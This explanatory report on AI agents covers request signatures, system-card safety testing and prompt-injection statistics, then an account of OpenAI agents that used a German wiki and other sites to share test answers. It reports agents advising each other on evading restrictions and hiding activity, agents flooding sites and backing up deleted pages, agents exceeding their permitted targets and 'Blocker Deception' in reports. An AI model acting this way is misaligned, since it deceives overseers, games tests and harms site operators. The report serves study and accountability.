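- Google signs some requests from Google-Agent and calls this experimental. It advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and domain lookups.
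- Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other businesses run their agents.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Vercel, which hosts websites, and Shopify, which runs online shops, have also added support for the protocol.

It is harder to tell how much traffic carries a signature. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and Rijo puts the machine share of requests at 57.4%. Both figures combine signed and unsigned traffic and include crawlers as well as agents. Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature, so a shop that admitted only signed visitors would turn away nearly all its human customers.

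### Who operates the agent

A valid signature shows that someone with a private key belonging to agentbuilder.example signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not establish who operates the agent. If the shop already knows that an address belongs to OpenAI, the signature is good evidence that the request came from OpenAI's systems. If someone registered the address yesterday, the shop learns only that the next visitor with the same address is probably the same party. A dishonest operator can abandon the address and register another.

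Even a signature from a well-known company may not identify the business the shop needs to know about. Amazon signs AgentCore traffic with one key for the whole service, although it plans separate keys for each customer. The shop can therefore see that an agent runs on Amazon's service but not which business deployed it. Cloudflare's "signed agents" category has the same problem. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines these as agents that users direct and whose infrastructure or remote browser signs the requests, so the company that signs may be neither the agent's builder nor its deployer.

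*Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an early IETF draft, proposes one remedy, an agent card similar to the one Chan and colleagues suggested. The card would state the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Because the operator writes the card, a signature can show where the card came from but not whether its contents are true.

Chan, Wei and colleagues go further in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) by proposing identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them. Someone would have to check the operator's legal identity, as a bank does when it opens an account. The check would make agents more expensive to run and give the checker more personal data.

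### Which user sent it

Suppose 500 people shop through the same agent, and one of them pays with stolen cards. All their requests carry the same builder's signature, so the shop can't use it to block that one customer. The signature deliberately leaves out the user's identity. The working group's charter excludes identifying the end user, and Meunier and Major advise against giving each person their own key because websites could use it to track them.

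In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. They compare it to identifying a particular Boeing 747 rather than just the model. An instance ID would let the shop block the session with the stolen cards without necessarily learning the customer's name, but the customer could start another session unless the builder linked the two sessions.

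Cloudflare now offers something close to that link, a "Hashed User ID" that lets its customers act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper from November, addresses agents that run on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), the paper's central principle is that a website should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a customer who comes through an agent, as it could if the customer had visited directly.

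How much privacy a customer loses depends on how widely the agent builder shares the customer's code. If every website received the same code, the sites could combine their records of that person, even without a name. A different code for each site would prevent this and still let the shop recognise a returning thief.

Cloudflare sells bot controls to websites, so it benefits if they come to expect this information. It has also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take its ideas to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that the members are unnamed.

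Users could also choose an identity for themselves. Fortune (2026) describes a Cloudflare service that gives a user a permanent web address, which the user can assign to several agents while remaining pseudonymous. A shop could then build a history with customers without learning who they are, although a customer with a bad history might create a new identity.

### What the user authorised

The employee in the cartridge example asked for one black cartridge for less than $40. A signed request to buy forty cartridges would still be valid, because Web Bot Auth does not define how a user delegates authority to an agent. Meunier and Major illustrate this limit with an agent that works through another company's remote browser. Both can sign the request, which shows that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

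Payment systems establish an agent's authority through mandates, which are signed records of what a buyer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, includes an intent mandate, which sets out the request and its limits, such as "one black cartridge, under $40", and a cart mandate, which records the exact goods and price. If the employee is present, they approve the cart. If the agent is to buy later on its own, the employee signs the intent mandate in advance, and the agent may complete the purchase once the conditions are met.

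With an intent mandate, the shop or the payment company could reject an order for forty cartridges before taking any money. In a dispute, the mandate would also help show whether the employee gave a bad instruction or the agent went beyond a good one. Neither would be possible with a signature that identified only the agent builder.

Mandates work less well when the instruction is vague. An agent could buy a $39 cartridge that does not fit the printer and still stay within every limit in the mandate. A hidden instruction on a product page could also steer it towards a poor choice that the mandate allows. The employee can reduce this risk by specifying the printer model, but a mandate that covers every mistake would take longer to write than the order.

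Card companies have connected payments to signed requests. According to Rijo, Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard in October 2025 to build the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare also offers wallets that agents can spend from with the user's permission. Fortune reports that these wallets have optional guardrails against spending sprees, so a user can still give an agent more freedom than is wise.

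### Whether it behaves well

An identified agent can still overload a website or order the wrong goods. In *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), Cloudflare accepts that identity does not guarantee good behaviour. It will keep checking whether verified bots follow robots.txt and whether they slow down when a site responds that they have sent too many requests.

These checks make a signature more useful because a site can attach a record of behaviour to a name that others cannot easily copy. But the checks mostly measure the conduct expected of a crawler. An agent could respect every limit on the cartridge shop's site and still invent a complaint to get a refund. The shop would have to detect this from its own records or from tests of the agent.

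Some engineers doubt that websites should start with identity. At the working group's November 2025 meeting in Montréal, Alissa Cooper called it a poor proxy for reputation or good behaviour, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. Cloudflare similarly writes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A site mainly worried about overload may benefit more from limiting requests than from identifying who sends them.

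### An agent in the user's own browser

Signing is simplest when an agent runs on its builder's servers, because the private key can stay there. Perplexity's Comet browser, however, runs on the shopper's computer. If Perplexity put one private key into every copy of the browser, someone could extract it and sign requests as Perplexity. If each copy had its own key, websites could use the key to track the shopper. Perplexity could instead sign each request on its servers, but the servers would have to know which page the request was for, at least if the signature covered the path.

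Signing is also voluntary, and Perplexity has little reason to make Comet's Assistant easier for Amazon to block. Meunier and Major write that the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. They warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated or trying to hide.

Cloudflare is working with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge on a different approach for browsers. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes PACT, a planned protocol whose tokens would help websites separate legitimate visitors from harmful ones, whether human or agent, without letting the sites track them. Such a token could assure Amazon that a visitor was legitimate, but it would not have to reveal that Comet's Assistant was doing the shopping. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* warns that websites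 may demand more proof once browsers can supply it, such as proof that the visitor has a Google account.

A person who runs OpenClaw at home could also sign requests, using a key published on their own website. In February 2026, Pauly circulated a proposal that would make this easier by letting a request carry a pseudonymous public key, without needing a website. GitHub could then have confirmed that the same key signed every request from MJ Rathbun, but Shambaugh would still not have known whom to contact.

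### A stolen key

Someone who steals an agent builder's private key can sign requests that look genuine to every website. The draft provides no way to revoke a key immediately. The builder can only remove the stolen key from the published list and wait for websites to fetch the new version.

Suppose the cartridge shop fetches the list at 9:30 and keeps it for 24 hours, as the draft's sample list allows. The builder discovers the theft and removes the key from the list at 10:00. The shop may keep accepting the thief's signatures until 9:30 the next morning. Giving signatures short expiry times doesn't help much, because the thief can keep making new ones.

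Taking the whole list offline would not help either, because the draft tells websites to keep their stored keys when they cannot reach the list. Otherwise, a brief outage would make an honest agent unrecognisable everywhere. A builder could tell websites to store the list for only an hour, but this would increase traffic and reduce protection during an outage. The builder could also ask Cloudflare to block the key, which would protect sites on Cloudflare's network but not those that check signatures themselves.

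A theft also weakens the signature as evidence. If an agent places forty unwanted orders, the builder can say that a thief signed them, and the shop needs the builder's own logs to test that claim.

### A small developer and a large network

Anyone with a website can publish a key and start signing requests, but getting other websites to trust the signature is harder. Cloudflare requires operators to register their key lists before it treats their traffic as verified. Agent Community's critical blog post *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* says operators must also apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic. Cloudflare removes agents from its list when their traffic stops and lists them again when it resumes.

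A minimum volume makes sense if Cloudflare needs enough traffic to judge an agent's behaviour. But a new developer may struggle to reach it, because websites may block the agent until it is verified, and a blocked agent can't build up traffic. The cartridge shop could check signatures itself and admit the agent, but a shop that pays Cloudflare to manage bots is unlikely to make that effort for one unfamiliar developer.

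The working group must consider this because its charter commits it to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks" and addressing effects on the openness of the web. The draft meets the technical part of that duty, since anyone can sign requests without a company's permission. But websites and the networks they use still decide whom to trust, and the draft can't make a large network accept a small developer.

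### Anonymity and the open web

At the Montréal meeting, several engineers questioned whether the group should identify bots at all. Eric Rescorla defended anonymous browsing and wanted to focus on protecting sites from heavy traffic. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer group whose bot checks the prices that an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices or block it. Gillmor also expected that disguised bots would continue anyway and that Web Bot Auth would therefore mainly create "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

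Supporters replied that the present system already treats agents badly. Thibault Meunier, who wrote the first draft, said that one aim was fair access for bots. Slides from an earlier IETF meeting also made this case: systems built to stop abuse look for automation, so they treat agents as guilty by association. An agent that can identify itself might be treated better. But Samuel Schlesinger agreed that enabling a site to block the consumer group would be a bad outcome, and the chairs acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

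*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) builds on the objection to propose an alternative, in which an organisation called an anchor vets each bot's operator and issues a credential. The bot can then show a website that it holds a credential from that anchor by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The website learns which anchor issued the credential but not which bot holds it, and can still limit the number of requests each bot makes.

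This would stop the shop from singling out the price-checking bot by its credential, though the shop might still recognise it by its IP address or behaviour. The shop would lose some control, because it could not block one bot by name, keep a record of what each bot did or match a bot to its entry in robots.txt. An operator might also obtain several credentials if registration were cheap. Rescorla and Barnes caution that the design has not yet had much security analysis.

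Anonymous credentials still need a gatekeeper, because someone has to run the anchors and decide which operators qualify. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a large network could be its own anchor, which might put Cloudflare in much the same position as before. But Cloudflare could not use a credential it had issued to identify the bot on a particular website.

The two approaches suit different tasks. A bot that only reads public prices can reasonably stay anonymous as long as it does not overload the site. An agent that signs in and spends a customer's money gives up most of its anonymity anyway, and the shop needs to know whom to contact if the order is wrong. The working group set aside 40 minutes for each proposal in its July agenda (IETF, 2026). Six weeks later, it adopted the signature draft.

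## Agent system cards: testing the product and not only the model

A shop that knows which company runs an agent still has to judge how the agent will behave, as does a firm that wants to use one. The best public evidence is usually a system card, but few cards cover the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues found at most four that do among the thirty products they studied.

### Why a model's results do not carry over

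The same model can be dangerous in one product and harmless in another. If an agent that buys printer cartridges has memory, a hidden instruction stored on Monday can affect an order on Friday. If its scaffold blocks payments above $40, any larger order the model places will fail.

A capability test from November 2026 illustrates how much a model's scaffold can affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it has to work out the rules for itself. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to the test's maker, ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 measures skill and not safety, but a scaffold that helps a model finish more tasks can also help it finish harmful ones.

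Safety results also depend on the setup around the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes figures that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 system card in August. Prompt injections rarely worked when testers typed them directly into the chat, but worked more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how most attacks reach an agent.

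Instructions in the scaffold also affect safety. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without such a prompt. A business that builds an agent on the API has to supply those instructions itself.

The clearest comparison comes from SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on variants of one trained model with different safeguards. In a test about evading biological screening, an early variant without the system-level classifiers (separate filters around the model) rarely refused requests, while variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every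 request.

The test covered refusals rather than an agent at work, but its lesson applies to agents. Someone who tested only the finished product would have found nothing wrong and missed how much depended on one filter. The early model's results alone would have made the product look worse than it was. Customers need both sets of results, particularly if they can switch the filter off.

### What OpenAI tested in ChatGPT Agent

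System cards for models already included some agent tests before ChatGPT Agent came out. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) devotes about three of its more than 120 pages to agentic safety. Those pages cover malicious uses of computer control and coding, and prompt injection during computer use.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) followed in July and covered one product. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the card is still a useful example of the method. It separates risks by whether they start with a stranger's hidden instruction, the agent's own mistake, or a user's harmful request. The table gives the main results alongside those for the o3-based version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent.

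| Desired behaviour | Test | ChatGPT Agent | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore planted instructions | Artificial examples, text browser | 99.5% | Not given |
| Ignore planted instructions | Scenarios that human attackers had found, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Protect data already in the conversation | Attempts to extract it, visual browser | 78% | 80% |
| Protect data the agent would have to fetch | Attempts to extract it, visual browser | 67% | 75% |
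| Ask before a relevant action | Share of such actions with a confirmation | 91% | 92.1% |
| Ask before a financial transaction | The same, for critical actions | 100% | Not given |
| Refuse tasks that invade privacy | Harmful requests | 98.5% | Not given |
| Refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers | Harmful requests | 89% | 98% |

The 99.5% figure comes from the easiest test. When attackers tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out, the model failed to stop a third of the attempts. The new product also did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both data-theft tests, and it failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, up from 2%.

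OpenAI notes that the prompt-injection figures cover the model without the product's other defences. Those included automated monitors and filters, limits on what the command line could download, and a watch mode that paused work on sensitive sites when the user looked away. OpenAI also switched off memory at launch so that attackers could not steal data from it. The card gives no combined figure for these defences, so a customer could not tell how often an attack would succeed against the finished product.

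The confirmation test comes closer to testing the product. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and gives buying the wrong product as an example of a mistake. The agent asked in 91% of cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Among critical actions, it asked before every financial transaction and permission change, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. But these figures only measure whether the agent asked, so the test counts a success even if an employee approves an order for forty cartridges without reading the request.

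Some samples were very small. OpenAI ran eight manual tests for accidental sharing of sensitive data, and the agent passed all of them. An agent that made this mistake in 30% of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight tests. The card does not give the number of cases used to calculate the percentages in the table, so the 100% for financial transactions could be based on twenty cases or two thousand. Evaluators would need about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

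Several cybersecurity organisations also attacked the product before launch, but OpenAI did not name them. It withheld the details of the attacks to avoid helping future attackers. That is a good reason to keep the text of an attack secret, but a weaker one for leaving out who the testers were, how long they had and how many of their attacks worked.

### Agent tests in the model cards of 2026

During 2026 OpenAI put more and more agent tests into the cards for its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, has sections on accidental destruction of data and on confirmations during computer use. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered a much longer list, including:

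- whether the model respects warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer
- whether it leaves a planted temptation alone while it struggles with a hard security problem
- whether it misleads the user when its search tool is broken
- how it behaves in realistic work environments
- whether it exchanges messages with other agents when it should not.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research organisation Apollo Research contributed outside tests. OpenAI also simulated deployment using its own staff's Codex traffic to forecast misbehaviour before release. The simulation is the closest of these methods to testing a product, because the tasks come from real use of a real scaffold. Its results are less informative about other people's agents, which may handle tasks that OpenAI's engineers rarely need help with, such as answering questions about a returns policy.

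OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. On its launch page, OpenAI also reports results from a test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test gives the model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

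The 48% was measured on Sol without its production safeguards, so it isn't the rate customers would have encountered. The zero is encouraging, but it comes from one model on one test. Before the end of the month, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI was holding back the next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

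GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the highlights of its system card. OpenAI found that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agentic work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". An agent with this fault that was asked to order a printer cartridge might fail to open the file that names the printer, guess which printer it was, and report that it had ordered the right cartridge.

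According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in the Codex scaffold substantially reduce the omissions. Codex customers therefore get a more candid agent than businesses that connect the same model to their own software without knowing that it needs such instructions.

The similar scores do not reassure Mowshowitz. Agents take on harder work with each generation, so a model that only matches its predecessor may fall further short of what its work requires. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes good results harder to trust.

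Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two products share one underlying model, but Fable adds strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic has tested much the same things across this family. The September card for Mythos 5.1, like the Opus 5 card, covers malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence campaigns that an agent runs by itself, and prompt injection. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious agentic requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and was more robust than any earlier Anthropic model on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

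In the card for the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and applied the agentic results to Fable 5 "by extension". That is reasonable for a prompt injection that depends only on the model, but less so where the extra safeguards could change the outcome, for instance by blocking a legitimate security task halfway through.

The 2025 card covered fewer behaviours than the newer cards, but it tied them to one product with its launch settings. The newer cards test a model that will run inside thousands of products. Many of their headline results are also comparisons, such as "most robust model to date", which can help a builder choose between models but can't be used to estimate how many attacks a shop should expect.

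### How small risks add up

A low failure rate can still lead to frequent failures if an agent meets many attacks. Let p be the probability that one attack succeeds. The attack fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the attacks all fail with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. Other values look like this:

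| Success rate of one attack | After 10 attacks | After 100 attacks | After 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The rates of 0.5% and 5% match the failure rates of ChatGPT Agent's model in the two tests with planted instructions. Some real attacks succeed far more often. OpenAI describes an attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests when the user made one particular request. If five employees each made that request with such an email in their inbox, and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one attack succeeded.

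Attempts are seldom fully independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose 5% of attacks always work against a given agent and the rest never do. Sending one randomly chosen attack a hundred times succeeds with a probability of only 5%, because repeating an attack doesn't change its result. Sending a hundred different attacks brings the probability back to about 99%.

Risk may also be concentrated in a few places. For example, an average attack success rate of 1% could come from one firm in ten having careless settings and a 10% rate, while the other nine are safe. After a hundred attacks on every firm, the careless firms would almost certainly have suffered a successful attack, but they make up only 10% of the total. If every firm had a 1% rate, about 63% would have suffered one.

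If an attacker learns from each failure, p rises with every attempt and the risk is higher than the formula suggests. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that persistent attackers got past the defences more than half the time. Builders can also learn, by attacking their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for weaknesses in the browser agent so that OpenAI can repair them. The rate in a card may be out of date within weeks if either side learns.

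Dependence between outcomes matters most when many firms use the same model. If 10,000 firms each face one attack with a 1% success rate, the expected number of successes is 100 whether or not the outcomes are linked. If the outcomes are independent, the total will be close to 100. If every agent reacts in exactly the same way, there is a 99% chance that no attack succeeds and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

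### Two benchmarks from outside the model developers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan, whose benchmark Anthropic used for Mythos 5, invited the public to repeatedly attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. An attack succeeded if it made the agent break a rule of its deployment, for instance by opening data without permission or making an illicit payment. Participants sent 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

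That is a success rate of a little over 3%, yet nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. At 3.3% per attempt, the formula gives a 29% chance of at least one success after 10 attempts and 97% after 100. This matches the results only roughly, because the participants could adapt their attacks and some rules were easier to break than others. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more robust. The models date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but a low average success rate can still mean near-certain failure under persistent attack, because the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt.

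*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with 150 tasks on a simulated desktop that includes an email client, a code editor and a browser. The tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour, which are close to the three sources of risk in OpenAI's card. Agents built on o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with many harmful requests, were fairly vulnerable to even simple injections and occasionally took unsafe actions unprompted.

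*OS-Harm* uses a language model to judge each run, and its safety verdicts agreed well but not perfectly with those of human reviewers (an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 is complete agreement). That is enough agreement to rank agents whose safety differs widely, but not to establish that an agent fails only once in a thousand runs.

Outside benchmarks let customers compare models from different companies on the same tasks, which the companies' own tests do not. But a developer can raise a model's score by training it on published attacks without making it much safer against new ones. These benchmarks also usually run the model in the researchers' scaffold rather than in the product on sale.

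### Whether every deployment needs its own test

Since most agents are built on a few models, there is a good case for concentrating tests on those models. Their developers have the staff, money and access to run tests that a small agent builder could not. Zou and colleagues found that successful attacks often carry over from one model or task to another. If thousands of firms each ran their own tests, they would probably find many of the same faults.

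But a good model score cannot show whether a builder has connected a payment tool without a spending limit, whether a filter is switched off, or whether the scaffold lacks the instructions that make Codex more candid. These faults are in the product, and the model developer may never see them.

Builders cannot test every possible deployment, though. A platform with three models and ten optional tools allows 3 × 2^10, or 3,072, combinations before a customer writes any instructions. A builder could start with the most permissive combination, since an agent that does no serious harm there will usually be safe with fewer permissions. The exception is an agent that responds to a restriction by looking for a way around it, as several did in 2026, so the builder should also test what the agent does when it is blocked.

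It makes sense for the model developer to test general tendencies and for the agent builder to test the product with both its default and its riskiest settings. The deployer then only has to test what it has added. For an agent that answers questions from a public web page, an afternoon of testing with fifty questions may be enough. For an agent that can issue refunds, testers also need to try attacking it, and someone has to repeat the tests when the model changes.

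### A card for a third-party product

Suppose a software company sells shops a customer service agent built on another company's model, and the agent can pay refunds of up to $50. A useful card for it would contain entries like these, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact combination | Model and scaffold versions, order lookup, refunds up to $50, memory off, test dates |
| Safeguards | Results with the default filter on, and again with it off |
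| Ordinary errors | 12 wrong answers to 600 questions about a sample returns policy |
| Prompt injection | 400 different attacks in emails and web pages, 10 attempts each; 9 attacks worked at least once |
| Approvals | 2 missed requests in 500 cases that needed one, and 31 unnecessary requests |
| Stopping | The agent halted within four seconds in all 50 trials, but could not recall refunds already paid |
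| Outside testers | Names, dates of access, the version they received and whether they may publish |
| Untested conditions | Languages other than English, tasks longer than an hour |
| Changes | The builder repeats every test before it switches models, and sends customers the results |

The entry on prompt injection gives the number of attacks and the number of attempts because a customer needs both to judge the risk from repeated exposure. The builder could take other results, such as refusals of requests about weapons, from the model developer's card, but it would have to name that card and confirm that its product keeps the safeguards behind those results.

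None of these tests would use the shop's own returns policy, so the shop would still need its own test questions.

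## OpenAI's agents on other people's websites in 2026

System cards help people who are choosing an agent, but in May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was still training or evaluating reached websites whose owners had not chosen one. The sites included DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare.

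OpenAI held nearly every role in these incidents, having trained the model, built and deployed the agent, and set its task. The divided responsibility that complicates a HubSpot agent therefore does not explain what went wrong. The affected parties still waited months to learn who was responsible. That delay can be broken down by when the agents acted, when OpenAI knew, when the affected party heard from OpenAI, and when the public found out.

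### DseWiki, from May to September

DseWiki is about 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ictbusiness.biz's *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Most of the dates below for the agents' activity come from Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, and the later ones mainly from Reuters, which broke the story.

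| Date (2026) | Event | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on another wiki | Agents act |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki | Agents act |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and deletes them as spam | The site notices, without knowing the source |
| 16 June | Activity surges to about 13,000 edits in a week | Agents act |
| 22 June | The edits stop | OpenAI may know |
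| 1–2 July | Agents post a last burst of edits on a different topic | Agents act |
| Weeks before 4 September | OpenAI officials learn of the incident, according to insiders | OpenAI knows |
| 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters publish their findings | The public finds out |
| 9 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has not contacted the wiki's host | The affected party is still waiting |

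It is unclear when OpenAI learned that its agents were editing the German wiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits had stopped abruptly in June after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the activity and shut the agents down.

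Both accounts could be true. An engineer could have stopped a misbehaving test in June without telling the security team, and executives might not have heard about it until August. OpenAI did not say what it knew or when. If employees intervened in June, they did not prevent the July edits.

The agents seem to have used the wiki to pass each other answers. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes timed research tasks in which agents looked up figures such as wages from US census data. The time limits shrank to as little as 13 seconds per answer, and later groups of agents received the same questions as earlier ones, so they could reuse the answers earlier agents had left. The agents also exchanged advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they did. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*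 (2026) instead says the activity was probably a test of hacking ability. OpenAI has not publicly clarified which explanation is correct.

Reports give different totals because they count different things. The researchers report about 18,000 posts across six wikis, and ictbusiness.biz reports nearly 17,000 agent edits on DseWiki. The researchers' published data set, which anyone can check, is smaller but large enough to establish the scale of the activity. It contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki.

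### How outsiders traced the edits to OpenAI

The research team included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. They found the edits in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents on the internet. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so they relied on what the agents had written and what the site's server had stored:

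- Names: the agents used about 3,700 names that they had given themselves. About half suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Addresses: about 98.5% of the DseWiki edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- Speed and subject: the agents worked faster than people can, and concentrated on narrow technical questions of the kind AI companies use in tests.
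- Visits: the server logs showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees.

The names are the weakest evidence, because anyone can sign a post "OpenAIResearcher". People posed as agents on Moltbook, and a model can be wrong about which company made it. Azure has many other customers, and some of them run OpenAI's models there. The speed and the questions suggest that an AI system was being tested, but they don't identify its owner.

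The visits make those explanations much less likely. Another company testing agents on Azure could have made the edits, but that would not easily explain why OpenAI employees then kept opening an almost abandoned German wiki that nobody had yet written about. Together with insiders' statements, the evidence made OpenAI's involvement very likely before the company confirmed it. The evidence did not show which model was responsible, what instructions it had received or whether anyone at OpenAI had been watching.

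An OpenAI spokesperson said that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let the company see the report before publication. OpenAI confirmed the incident afterwards, which settled the main question for DseWiki.

Attribution to OpenAI's agents is less certain for the other sites that investigators found over the following days. Some investigators found unusual strings of text from the wiki on other sites, while others compared usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Everyone they spoke to counted more than ten new sites, but the totals varied, with one counting 18 and Von Arx's group counting 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, and OpenAI did not directly address the number.

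The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link shorteners at two universities. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report.

Separately, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that this was not a successful hack, but also that the site operator, not OpenAI, discovered and reported the activity.

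All these searches are more likely to find incidents on sites that keep a public record. Anyone can read a wiki's edit history, but an ordinary web server's logs are private, so outsiders would have had little chance of finding a similar incident on a site without a public history.

### What the clean-up cost

A moderator deleted the agents' pages by hand every evening for weeks. At the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. When agents noticed the deletions, they made backup copies of pages. Agents also replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and someone restored it each time.

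The agents created about 4,584 pages in all, compared with the 2,640 that people had written on the wiki since 2001. Even at 100 pages an evening, deleting them would take more than six weeks.

Reports differ on who ran DseWiki. Cornelißen names Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Graz, Austria, who confirmed to the broadcaster ORF that the site was his. Satter and Seetharaman describe Leitner as the host of DseWiki and five other affected wikis, and say a separate operator, whom they could not reach, spent hours cleaning up. Either way, the person who cleaned up had no connection to the test.

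Leitner held "the people and organizations behind" the AI responsible and did not want people to blame the AI itself. On 4 September he put a notice on the front page saying that editing now required a password, available from him. The password protects the wiki from further agents, but programmers can no longer correct a page without asking, as any of them could for 25 years.

In June the site came close to a control gap. The moderator knew about the agents but could not delete pages fast enough, while OpenAI, which could stop them, may not have known about them. Requiring a password sooner would have helped, but would have meant giving up the open editing that the moderator was trying to preserve. A signed request naming OpenAI would have given the moderator someone to contact on 2 June.

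### The Medicare statistics portal

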